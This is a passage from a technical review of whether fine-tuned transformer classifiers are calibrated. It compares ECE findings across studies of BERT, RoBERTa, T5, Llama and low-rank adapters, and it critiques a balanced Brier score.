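The condition also has to hold separately for each population of inputs, so under the theory the same network can be well calibrated in-domain and poorly calibrated out-of-domain. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training with label smoothing, which trains the network toward probabilities that differ from the true frequencies.

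### Masked words and preserved features

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested whether pretrained networks are calibrated before fine-tuning. They hid 15% of the words in texts and had RoBERTa predict them. Its ECE was 3.89% on WikiText-103, which is part of its pretraining corpus, and between 2.68% and 7.52% on Desai and Durrett's six datasets. When they hid half of the words, the ECE rose to only 4.30% on WikiText-103, and to 10.12% on the tweets, the highest of any dataset.

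He and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on QQP and tracked its average confidence on questions, tweets and passages from WikiText-103. Confidence rose on all three and was always highest on the WikiText passages, where it reached nearly 100% after three epochs, even though these passages have nothing to do with whether two questions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning also made the network's internal representations of the three sources much harder to tell apart. He and colleagues concluded that the network was forgetting features that had helped it respond sensibly to unfamiliar text.

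They tested this with several methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state. One applies weight decay towards the pretrained weights instead of towards zero. Another, Mixout, randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values during each update. Their own method, joint learning, makes the network continue to predict masked words while it learns the task. One version does this on the task's own text, and the other uses WikiText-103 and trains the network to match the pretrained model's probabilities for the masked words. The table gives the ECE for each method, averaged over five runs.

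| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21% | 4.06% | 2.44% | 10.09% | 1.38% | 8.80% |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 1.71% | 0.87% | 1.25% | 8.01% | 1.29% | 8.21% |
| Mixout | 1.70% | 1.14% | 1.17% | 5.75% | 0.78% | 7.52% |
| Joint learning, task text | 0.67% | 1.26% | 0.57% | 6.49% | 0.91% | 7.64% |
| Joint learning, general text | 1.09% | 1.20% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 1.94% | 5.23% |

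The first row confirms Desai and Durrett's results for RoBERTa. All four methods lowered the ECE on all three out-of-domain datasets. Joint learning with general text produced the largest drop, cutting the ECE on the tweets from 10.09% to 1.27% without lowering accuracy. Small trainable adapters, which leave the pretrained weights frozen, also helped on most datasets but raised the in-domain ECE on SWAG.

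These results are good evidence that staying close to the pretrained network helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by preserving features. Every method in the table also limits how closely the network can fit its training set, and earlier experiments with weight decay suggest that this alone can reduce overconfidence. Joint learning also penalizes the size of the network's final representation of each text. Smaller representations tend to produce smaller logits, which Joo and Chung also aimed for with their penalty.

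It is also slightly misleading to say that fine-tuned models "lose" calibration. On QQP, the ECE was 4.23% for masked words before fine-tuning and 2.44% for classification afterwards, so there was no loss in-domain. Out-of-domain, the ECE could be higher after fine-tuning, for instance on HellaSWAG, where it was 3.18% before and 8.80% after. However, the before and after figures measure different tasks, and a pretrained network that is well calibrated on masked words is not necessarily well calibrated in other uses. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) used factual statements to compare five pairs of models with similar accuracy, each with one masked-word model and one that predicts the next word. The masked-word models were much worse calibrated, probably because their training does not give them a proper probability for a whole sentence.

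### Newer encoders and recent replications

Later papers cite Desai and Durrett for opposite claims. Błasiok and colleagues cite their work as evidence that language models are calibrated, while He and colleagues cite it as evidence that fine-tuned language models are overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) takes a middle position, that BERT and RoBERTa are better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues studied but still have room to improve.

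The broadest replication is Xiao, Liang and colleagues' *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA in two sizes, with six runs each, on film reviews, MNLI and SWAG. All four newer encoders had lower in-domain ECEs than BERT, and all five were worse calibrated out-of-domain. ELECTRA, which is pretrained to spot words that another network has replaced, was the best calibrated overall. It also made the fewest errors, so its low ECE may partly reflect better generalization.

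The large versions had roughly three times as many parameters as the small ones. In-domain, they were slightly worse calibrated on two tasks but clearly better on SWAG. They were also better calibrated out-of-domain. If size were the main cause of overconfidence, the larger networks would have been worse throughout.

Results on smaller datasets are more mixed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares a large version of DeBERTa, fine-tuned on five tasks for up to five epochs, with logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs.

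| Task | Training examples | DeBERTa F1 | DeBERTa ECE | Word-count model ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 14,939 | 0.980 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Question types (TREC-6) | 4,869 | 0.971 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Home-assistant requests (HWU64) | 7,871 | 0.939 | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Financial sentiment | 3,090 | 0.870 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 15,330 | 0.703 | 14.1% | 6.9% |

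DeBERTa was better calibrated than the word-count model on four tasks, but its ECE was low only where it made few errors. On TREC-6, it got 2.4% of the 500 test questions wrong, so its ECE of 2.1% is close to the maximum of 2.4% for a network that is overconfident throughout. On hate speech, DeBERTa was much worse calibrated than the word-count model. DeBERTa gave 54% of the posts a confidence of at least 0.9 and was right on 84% of those. Hate speech had the most training examples of the five tasks, so the number of training examples alone does not predict calibration.

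Other recent encoders need larger corrections than Desai and Durrett's did. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), four encoders based on ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, had ECEs of 8.0% to 8.9% after fine-tuning on biomedical decisions. Temperature scaling roughly halved them. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports an average in-domain temperature of 2.1 for two fine-tuned encoders, well above the highest in-domain value in Desai and Durrett's experiments. Even with that correction, the two encoders had out-of-domain ECEs of 12.0% and 10.1%. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained six encoders of 17 million to 1 billion parameters to choose among options described in words, and these were also overconfident on tasks absent from their training data.

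Low in-domain ECE can also depend on cues that work only in that domain. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five encoders for at most three epochs to classify news stories by topic, and all five had an ECE of about 1%. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if one of the three words that most influenced it was strongly associated with the predicted class in the data, and 92% to 97% of predictions met this definition. The measure is broad, since a word like "President" is a reasonable sign of world news. But a network that is calibrated when such words are as reliable as they were in training can become overconfident when they are less reliable.

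People often disagree about the correct label in tasks like SNLI and MNLI, which limits what in-domain ECE can show. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa on 3,113 sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people. After standard recalibration on the majority label, the models still had ECEs of 10% to 12% when measured against the full spread of human judgments. Fitting a single temperature to softened labels instead reduced ECE to 4.2% for RoBERTa and 2.7% for DeBERTa.

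## The case that fine-tuned transformers are still overconfident

Desai and Durrett published their favourable results in 2020. The same year, Kong, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* that BERT was badly overconfident on data from the same source as its training data.

### BERT on news posts, articles and questions

Kong and colleagues trained a convolutional network and BERT on 15 of the 20 categories in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of news posts that Guo and colleagues had also used. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but had a higher ECE (9.5% against 4.0%). Its ECE was about three quarters of its error rate, while the convolutional network's was about one quarter. BERT was also overconfident on posts from the five categories left out of training, where no answer could be right.

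They then fine-tuned BERT on three collections, each in a full and a reduced version, with five runs per task.

| Task | Classes | Training examples per class | Maximum epochs | Error | ECE | ECE / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News posts, reduced | 15 | 467 | 10 | 12.6% | 9.2% | 0.73 |
| News posts, full | 20 | 453 | 10 | 15.5% | 11.6% | 0.75 |
| Scientific articles, reduced | 100 | 168 | 10 | 18.1% | 6.8% | 0.38 |
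| Scientific articles, full | 134 | 168 | 10 | 20.6% | 6.7% | 0.33 |
| Questions, reduced | 8 | 2,000 | 5 | 26.4% | 10.1% | 0.38 |
| Questions, full | 10 | 2,000 | 5 | 28.1% | 10.5% | 0.37 |

The lowest of these ECEs is about two and a half times the highest in-domain ECE that Desai and Durrett found for BERT or RoBERTa.

Kong and colleagues blamed over-parameterization for BERT's overconfidence. BERT has about 12,000 parameters per training post in the 20-category task, compared with about 200 per example on SNLI. But a comparison between BERT and one convolutional network can't isolate the effect of size. Mukhoti and colleagues' convolutional network had an ECE of 17.9% on news posts, well above BERT's 11.6%, so the result of the comparison depends on how the smaller network is trained.

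Kong and colleagues' remedy is better evidence about the cause, because it adds artificial training examples without changing BERT's size. The method creates some of these by moving the numerical representation of one text slightly towards another and giving the result a mixed label, 90% from the first text and 10% from the second. Other examples lie far from any real text, and BERT learns to spread its probability over all the classes on these. With both kinds, ECE on the 20 categories fell from 11.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 84.5%. BERT's size is therefore not enough to make it badly overconfident. It is less clear that the artificial examples worked by making data less scarce, because mixed labels act much like label smoothing, which on its own reduced ECE to 6.2%.

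Guo and colleagues had already found overconfidence in fine-tuned image networks. They fine-tuned ResNets pretrained on ImageNet to recognize 200 bird species and 196 car models. ECE was 9.19% on birds and 4.3% on cars. Scarce labels may have contributed, since both tasks had only a few dozen labelled images per class, but they can't explain why ECE was more than twice as high on birds as on cars.

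### Confidence in wrong answers

To see how overconfidence develops during training, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, varied six factors: dataset difficulty, number of training examples, number of training steps, number of trainable parameters, model size, and whether the model was pretrained. They used RoBERTa and T5, which writes its answer as text, on film reviews, sentence pairs, news topics and question topics. Besides ECE, they tracked average confidence on right and wrong answers separately.

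All six factors affected calibration by changing how closely the model fitted its training data. At first, accuracy and confidence both rose, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept climbing, so ECE grew. Confidence in wrong answers increased throughout.

Larger models and pretrained models were also more confident in their wrong answers. When classifying questions by topic, a task on which accuracy had levelled off, the larger versions of both T5 and RoBERTa had higher ECEs. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier work found larger models better calibrated because it used very hard tests, on which increasing model size still improved accuracy substantially.

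In a separate comparison of calibration methods, Chen and colleagues found that T5 had an accuracy of 86.5% on MNLI, an average confidence of 94.9% and an ECE of 8.4%. On Amazon food reviews, the figures were 91.0%, 95.7% and 4.9%. When T5 was wrong, its average confidence was 84% on MNLI and 82% on the reviews. Chen and colleagues therefore doubt Desai and Durrett's conclusion. They think ECE is low on familiar data because models give nearly every answer high confidence and are usually right.

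High confidence in wrong answers is not itself a sign of bad calibration, though. In a perfectly calibrated classifier, an answer with confidence $c$ is wrong with probability $1 - c$. If its accuracy is $a$ and the variance of its confidence is $v$, its average confidence in wrong answers is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-c]} = a - \frac{v}{1-a}$$

A calibrated classifier that assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer is 90% confident in its mistakes. Its average confidence in mistakes falls only if its confidence varies between answers, which in a calibrated classifier means it better distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

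After temperature scaling, T5's results on the Amazon reviews fit this formula. ECE fell to 1.4%, but average confidence was still 73% on wrong answers and 92% on right ones. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same accuracy and the same average confidence on wrong answers would average about 93% on right ones, so the rescaled T5 was close to calibrated despite its high confidence on wrong answers.

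Average confidence is better evidence of overconfidence. Before rescaling, T5's average confidence on MNLI implied that 5.1% of its answers would be wrong, but 13.5% were, 2.6 times as many. The ratio of actual to implied errors was 2.1 on the Amazon reviews and at most about 1.3 for Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa on SNLI.

The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger out of domain. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs chosen to fool language models, the T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI was 31.3% accurate, slightly worse than random guessing, but its average confidence was 85.6%.

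### Fine-tuning on what a model already knows

Pretrained models can already produce some of the answers in their fine-tuning data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested whether this overlap affects calibration. They had Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, answer each training question several times, and classed the question as known or unknown depending on whether the answers were right. They then fine-tuned the model on six equal-sized sets of science questions, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known.

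ECE rose with the share of known questions in the training data, both on similar questions and on out-of-domain ones, but accuracy showed no such trend. When all the training questions were known, accuracy on new questions stopped improving after about 200 steps, while confidence kept rising and passed 85% on both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Training on unknown questions also gave better discrimination out-of-domain, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77 at step 600. Wang and colleagues found the same effect on ECE in three other models, and in Llama3-8B whether they updated all its weights or only small adapters.

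This fits the argument about the scale of the logits. Known questions have positive margins from the start, so larger logits immediately lower the loss on them, but raise the loss on questions the model still gets wrong. If this explanation is right, the benefit of unknown questions should shrink once the model has memorized them, so much longer training might remove it.

The result is compatible with the case for pretraining. Pretraining reduces errors on new inputs, which lowers the maximum ECE an overconfident model can have. But it also leaves the model less to learn from the labels, so confidence exceeds accuracy earlier in fine-tuning.

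Llama3-8B came close to that limit on five tasks after ordinary fine-tuning with adapters. The last column gives the ECE after label smoothing applied only to known examples.

| Task | Training examples | Error | ECE | ECE / error | ECE, targeted smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 4,452 | 15.2% | 11.2% | 0.74 | 2.5% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-C) | 1,119 | 18.6% | 16.5% | 0.89 | 4.8% |
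| Ambiguous references (Winogrande), small set | 580 | 22.0% | 20.5% | 0.93 | 8.9% |
| Ambiguous references (Winogrande), medium set | 2,258 | 15.5% | 14.8% | 0.95 | 4.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 8,427 | 9.9% | 9.5% | 0.96 | 2.0% |

To apply the smoothing, Wang and colleagues treated an example as known when its loss fell below a threshold that they updated during training. Smoothing all the examples, or a random set as large as the known set, gave worse overall results and lowered accuracy. This suggests that the benefit depends on smoothing known examples and doesn't come merely from lowering confidence in general. However, deleting a quarter of the known examples lowered ECE on ARC-C but raised it on OpenBookQA.

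Fine-tuning may not cause all of this overconfidence. Wang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of the models, and Nakkiran and colleagues found many such models overconfident before any further fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples

*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration before and after fine-tuning on very small datasets. It used a 783-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, an instruction-trained successor to T5. The results after fine-tuning are averages over three runs.

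| Task | Training examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE / error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five grades | 50 | 52.6% | 50.6% | 14.2% | 40.3% | 0.82 |
| Hate speech | 50 | 39.7% | 59.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% | 0.88 |
| Adversarial sentence pairs (ANLI) | 50 | 52.3% | 61.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% | 0.82 |
| Topics in party manifestos | 800 | 20.9% | 37.5% | 43.2% | 20.1% | 0.32 |

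On film reviews, fine-tuning nearly tripled the ECE and did not improve accuracy. On party manifestos, where the model started out very inaccurate and was fine-tuned on 16 times as many examples, fine-tuning more than halved the ECE. So fine-tuning can improve calibration when it teaches the model enough. More training data also lowered the ECE on film reviews. This is more direct evidence that scarce data is a cause than the comparison between tasks.

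The training procedure probably made the overconfidence worse. Training ran for up to 200 epochs, stopping early only when accuracy or F1, a related measure, stopped improving. Neither measure depends on how large the logits are.

Estienne et al., in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, also blame overfitting for the poor probabilities they found after fine-tuning on little data.

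But larger training sets do not always help. After four epochs of training, Khan and Misri's encoder had an average confidence 4.8 points above its accuracy with 5% of the labelled messages, and 6.6 points above with all of them. With all of them, it made about twice as many errors as its average confidence implied. Differences between dataset sizes were about as large as those between runs, so these figures don't establish that more data made overconfidence worse. With 5% of the data, only 14 messages were available for refitting the temperatures.

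### Whether high accuracy hides overconfidence

In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measures understate overconfidence. They fine-tuned small and large language models to classify text and compared them with logistic regression, which they treat as a well-calibrated baseline. The transformers were more accurate but markedly overconfident. Yet ECE and the Brier score sometimes made them look better calibrated than logistic regression. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' many correct predictions, which outweigh severe miscalibration on their few errors.

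The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The multiclass form in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* sums the squared differences over all classes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. A simpler form uses only the confidence $c$, and scores a right answer as $(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one as $c^2$. In a two-class task, the simpler form is half the full score.

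ECE can mislead. Suppose a transformer is right 98% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 1, while logistic regression is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. The transformer's ECE is 2% and logistic regression's is 5%, although the transformer is as overconfident as its accuracy allows. The transformer also has the better Brier score, 0.02 against about 0.16, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

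To correct for this, Fonseca and colleagues propose the Balanced Brier Score (BBS), which balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence bin. If $R_m$ and $W_m$ are the right and wrong answers in bin $B_m$, and each bin contains both, one formula that fits this description is

$$\mathrm{BBS} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \left[ \frac{1}{|R_m|} \sum_{i \in R_m} (1 - c_i)^2 + \frac{1}{|W_m|} \sum_{i \in W_m} c_i^2 \right]$$

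The table applies it to four imaginary classifiers, each of which gives every answer the same confidence. The Brier score here is the simpler form.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and calibrated | 95% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.453 |
| Accurate and overconfident | 95% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.049 | 0.490 |
| Accurate and underconfident | 95% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
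| Less accurate and calibrated | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.290 |

Lower is better on all three measures. The balanced score is worse for the overconfident classifier than for the calibrated one with the same accuracy, but it penalizes the calibrated one almost as heavily. This is because a calibrated classifier with 95% accuracy and constant confidence must be 95% confident even when it is wrong. The underconfident classifier gets the best balanced score, even though its probabilities are far too low.

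In a narrow bin, all the answers have nearly the same confidence $c$, and calibration depends on how many of them are right. If the right and wrong answers get equal weight as groups, whatever their numbers, the score is $\frac{1}{2}[(1-c)^2 + c^2]$, which doesn't depend on accuracy and is lowest at $c = 0.5$. Different weights could soften the effect, but any formula that weights the two groups equally in a narrow bin has this flaw.

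The balanced score also biases the comparison with logistic regression. In the table, the less accurate classifier has a much better balanced score than the accurate one, though both are perfectly calibrated. A more accurate transformer could therefore look worse than logistic regression even if neither had any calibration error.

The balanced score is also not a proper loss, since a classifier can improve it by reporting probabilities that differ from its best estimates. Ferrer and Ramos argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that proper losses are the right way to measure the overall quality of probabilities, and that calibration metrics are useful mainly for diagnosis during development. By that standard, the ordinary Brier score isn't biased when it favours the more accurate model, but it can't show on its own which model is better calibrated.

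Logistic regression is also an uncertain baseline. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) notes that it becomes calibrated as data grows without limit, if the labels follow a logistic model. Bai and colleagues proved that it is overconfident when data is limited, even when the labels do follow such a model, and text classifiers based on word counts often have more features than training examples. In Iqbal and colleagues' comparison, logistic regression had a higher ECE than DeBERTa on four of five tasks. Khan and Misri's simpler classifier, which counts short sequences of words, had an ECE of 15.9% with all the labels, against 7.0% for their encoder.

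Fonseca and colleagues' calibration curves, which compare confidence directly with accuracy, also indicated that the transformers in their experiments were overconfident. But the balanced score can't reliably measure how overconfident they were. Dividing ECE by the error rate, or comparing the number of errors with the number implied by the classifier's confidence, corrects for high accuracy without penalizing a calibrated classifier.

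### Why the studies disagree

The choice of metric does not explain the disagreement with Desai and Durrett. Their fine-tuned transformers had in-domain ECEs between 0.10 and 0.28 of the error rate. That ratio was 0.33 to 0.75 for Kong and colleagues' BERT and 0.74 to 0.96 for Wang and colleagues' Llama3-8B, while Chen and colleagues' T5 had ratios of 0.62 on MNLI and 0.54 on the Amazon reviews. Binning doesn't explain the MNLI result either, because T5's ECE there equalled the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, a difference that doesn't depend on bins.

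Having many classes doesn't seem to cause overconfidence directly. Of Kong and colleagues' six tasks, the one with 134 classes had the lowest ECE, both in absolute terms and as a share of error. In Wang and colleagues' results, that share was highest on BoolQ, which has only two possible answers. More classes may still contribute to overconfidence indirectly, by making a task harder.

The amount of labelled data fits the pattern better. Desai and Durrett's datasets all had more than 70,000 training examples, while Kong and colleagues' had between 7,010 and 22,552 and Wang and colleagues' had at most 8,427. But within these studies, the number of labels predicts calibration poorly. BoolQ had the most training examples of Wang and colleagues' five tasks. Of Kong and colleagues' three collections, the scientific articles had the fewest training examples per class, yet the ratio of ECE to error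 was about twice as high for the news posts.

The news posts may also have been harder because the test posts were written later than the training posts. Kong and colleagues used 7,532 test posts, the same number as in the standard split of 20 Newsgroups, which puts later posts in the test set. Some of the overconfidence on this supposedly in-domain task could therefore come from changes in what people were discussing.

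Training length also differed. Desai and Durrett trained for at most three epochs, whereas Kong and colleagues allowed five or ten and Li, Zhou and colleagues up to 200. The best evidence that this matters comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. Still, classifiers trained for a long time aren't always worse calibrated than other models. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) fine-tuned classifiers for 50 epochs to assign topics to news articles. Those based on BERT were better calibrated than the other models tested, including large language models given examples in the prompt. Each article could have several topics, so the classifiers decided yes or no for each topic separately. Most of these decisions were probably easy, since most topics don't apply to a given article.

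A harder task can raise or lower ECE. It allows more errors and hence a higher ECE, but it may also keep accuracy improving for longer, which delays the stage at which only confidence rises. Difficulty relative to the training data also matters, since Chen and colleagues found that calibration could be better out-of-domain than in-domain when the out-of-domain test was easier.

Model size does not distinguish the two groups of studies, since BERT was well calibrated in one group and badly calibrated in the other. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models with at least six layers had ECEs of about 3% when detecting whether a medical report contained an error, while a four-layer model had an ECE of 16.5%.

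Desai and Durrett's own datasets would allow a cleaner test of whether short training or plentiful data explains their favourable results. One could fine-tune RoBERTa on SNLI subsets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, once for three epochs and once for a fixed number of updates across all sizes. If ECE were low after three epochs on 1,000 pairs but rose with further training, the short schedule would explain much of their results. If ECE with 100,000 pairs stayed low even after many more updates, the amount of data would explain more of them.

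## Language models fine-tuned as classifiers with low-rank adapters

Adapters are a common way to fine-tune large language models because training them takes far less memory than updating every weight. They usually contain less than a thousandth as many weights as the model. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama3-8B on questions it could already answer raised its ECE, whether they updated all eight billion weights or only small adapters. This is evidence against the idea that overconfidence comes from having too many trainable weights.

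### How a low-rank adapter works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. For an input $a$, the layer's output becomes

$$h = W_0 a + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A a$$

$W_0$ is an $n_\text{out} \times n_\text{in}$ matrix, $A$ is $r \times n_\text{in}$, and $B$ is $n_\text{out} \times r$. $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands these to the size of the output. The rank $r$ is small, typically 8 or 16. The fixed scaling factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly a given $A$ and $B$ change the output. Training usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

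An adapter of rank $r$ for a matrix with $n_\text{in}$ inputs and $n_\text{out}$ outputs has $r(n_\text{in} + n_\text{out})$ weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the matrix's 16,777,216. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) put adapters on the output layer of the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B and on two matrices in each of its 32 layers. At rank 8, the formula gives about 4.5 million trainable weights. Their smallest dataset has 640 examples, so there were still about 7,000 trainable weights per example.

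A low rank doesn't keep the logits small either, because it limits the directions in which the weights can move but not how far they move. Multiplying the logits of $K$ classes by some factor only requires changing the $K$ rows of the output layer that produce them, and a change confined to $K$ rows has a rank of at most $K$. A rank-8 adapter on the output layer can therefore enlarge the logits of up to eight classes by any factor.

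### Classification heads and label tokens

A language model can produce class probabilities in two ways. One is to add a classification head, a new layer with one row of weights per class, which turns the model's final internal representation into $K$ logits. The head starts with random weights, so it has to learn the classes from the labelled examples.

The other way is to write the task as a prompt and read the probabilities of the possible answers, such as the tokens A, B, C and D. This amounts to using a head whose rows come from the pretrained output layer, so the model can classify before any fine-tuning. Estienne et al. extend the method to labels of several tokens. If $a_k$ is the name of class $k$, with tokens $a_k(1), \dots, a_k(M_k)$, and $p$ is the prompt, then

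$$P(a_k \mid p) = \prod_{m=1}^{M_k} P\bigl(a_k(m) \mid a_k(1), \dots, a_k(m-1), p\bigr), \qquad P(y_k \mid x) = \frac{P(a_k \mid p)}{\sum_j P(a_j \mid p)}$$

Suppose the labels are "Sport" and "World news", and the model gives "Sport" a probability of 0.3, "World" 0.4, and "news" 0.5 after "World". The two labels then have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4. These results leave out the other half of the probability, which the model gave to text that isn't a label.

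Without fine-tuning, these probabilities can be very poor. Estienne et al. measured them by normalized cross-entropy, which is 1 for a classifier that ignores the text and always predicts the overall class frequencies. A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.80 on film reviews but between 1.09 and 2.24 on four other tasks, with its worst score on bank customers' questions in 77 classes. Its answers were still better than always guessing the most common class. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on the two tasks with the fewest classes but scored 3.62 on the bank questions. Much of the problem was that the models favoured some labels regardless of the text, since an adjustable offset for each class helped more than a temperature alone.

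Neither Yang et al. nor Estienne et al. compared label tokens with a new classification head on the same model and data, so their results don't show which is better calibrated after fine-tuning.

### Overconfidence after training an adapter

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six sets of questions and read its confidence from label tokens. The table gives their results after 5,000 steps of four examples each, so the number of passes through a training set is 20,000 divided by its size.

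| Task | Passes over the data | Error | ECE | ECE / error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous references (Winogrande), small set | 31 | 32.6% | 31.2% | 0.96 | 3.15 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-C) | 18 | 33.7% | 31.0% | 0.92 | 3.28 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 9 | 15.3% | 13.4% | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Ambiguous references (Winogrande), medium set | 8 | 26.6% | 23.0% | 0.86 | 1.51 |
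| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 4 | 21.3% | 16.1% | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 2 | 13.9% | 4.0% | 0.29 | 0.35 |

On the small Winogrande set, the model was right about two thirds of the time, but its average confidence must have been close to 0.99. Its NLL of 3.15 is far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each option a probability of 0.5. The ratio of ECE to error falls steadily down the table. Because every run had the same number of steps, the model made fewer passes over the larger datasets, so the table cannot separate the effect of dataset size from that of the number of passes.

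Estienne et al. found the same problem with fewer examples. They trained adapters on between 32 and 2,464 labelled texts until the training loss stopped falling. This gave the lowest error rates of the fine-tuning methods they tried, but not the best probabilities. Label smoothing improved the cross-entropy, and so did using held-out examples to choose the number of training steps, then retraining on all the examples for that many steps. Both methods tended to raise the error rate slightly. An $L_2$ penalty did not help consistently.

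When they tried to correct the fine-tuned model's probabilities, offsets for individual classes no longer helped, and a single temperature worked best. Fine-tuning had evidently removed the model's preference for certain labels but left it overconfident in general. A correction fitted on the fine-tuning examples changed nothing because the model was already calibrated on them. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* reported the same pattern in image networks.

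### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Adapters may still be better than updating all the weights, which, in preliminary experiments by Estienne et al., gave extremely poor results on the smallest datasets and no advantage on the largest.

*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared the two approaches on RoBERTa-large, using tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The table gives the average ECE and its standard deviation across runs.

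| Task | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 8,500 | 13.6% ± 0.8 | 12.0% ± 2.5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | 3.5% ± 1.7 | 4.6% ± 0.1 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 105,000 | 7.2% ± 0.2 | 3.6% ± 1.1 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,700 | 11.1% ± 2.3 | 8.8% ± 1.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 2,500 | 10.4% ± 4.5 | 12.4% ± 0.7 |

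Only the difference on QNLI is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Full fine-tuning's ECE there was almost equal to its error rate of 7.4%, which is the upper limit for an overconfident network, while LoRA's ECE was about half its own error rate. On SST-2, LoRA's ECE was 92% of its error rate, despite 67,000 training examples. Overall, LoRA was about as well calibrated as full fine-tuning, but this doesn't mean that it was well calibrated.

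Trojan and Gebala also tested whether restricting the adapter further would make the classifier less overconfident. They trained a hypernetwork, a small network that generates the adapter matrices for all the layers, and then froze the $A$ matrices at random values so that it generated only the $B$ matrices. When the hypernetwork was a small transformer, freezing $A$ lowered ECE from 11.9% to 10.0% on CoLA and from 4.0% to 2.8% on SST-2. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 0.2 points, but the score on CoLA, a correlation with the true labels, fell from 64.4 to 60.7.

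They suggest that freezing $A$ works as regularization, but the evidence is mixed. With a simpler hypernetwork, freezing $A$ worsened ECE and task performance on both datasets. They did not freeze $A$ in an ordinary adapter, so it is unclear whether the benefit would carry over.

### Data, training length, rank and weight decay

The number of updates seems to explain more of the variation than the number of examples. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) trained rank-16 adapters on 500 examples for three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On new questions from the same sources, ECE was 22% to 42% of the error rate. Yang and colleagues used half the rank and slightly more examples in their small Winogrande set, but their ECE was 96% of the error rate. The main difference is probably that Yaldiz and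 colleagues trained for about 80 updates, or five passes through the data, while Yang and colleagues trained for 5,000 updates. The models and tasks also differed, and Yaldiz and colleagues chose their checkpoints by performance on the test set, which makes their results look somewhat better than they would be in practice.

Trojan and Gebala's training curves support this explanation. ECE on CoLA and SST-2 kept rising with longer training in every configuration, even while task performance was still improving.

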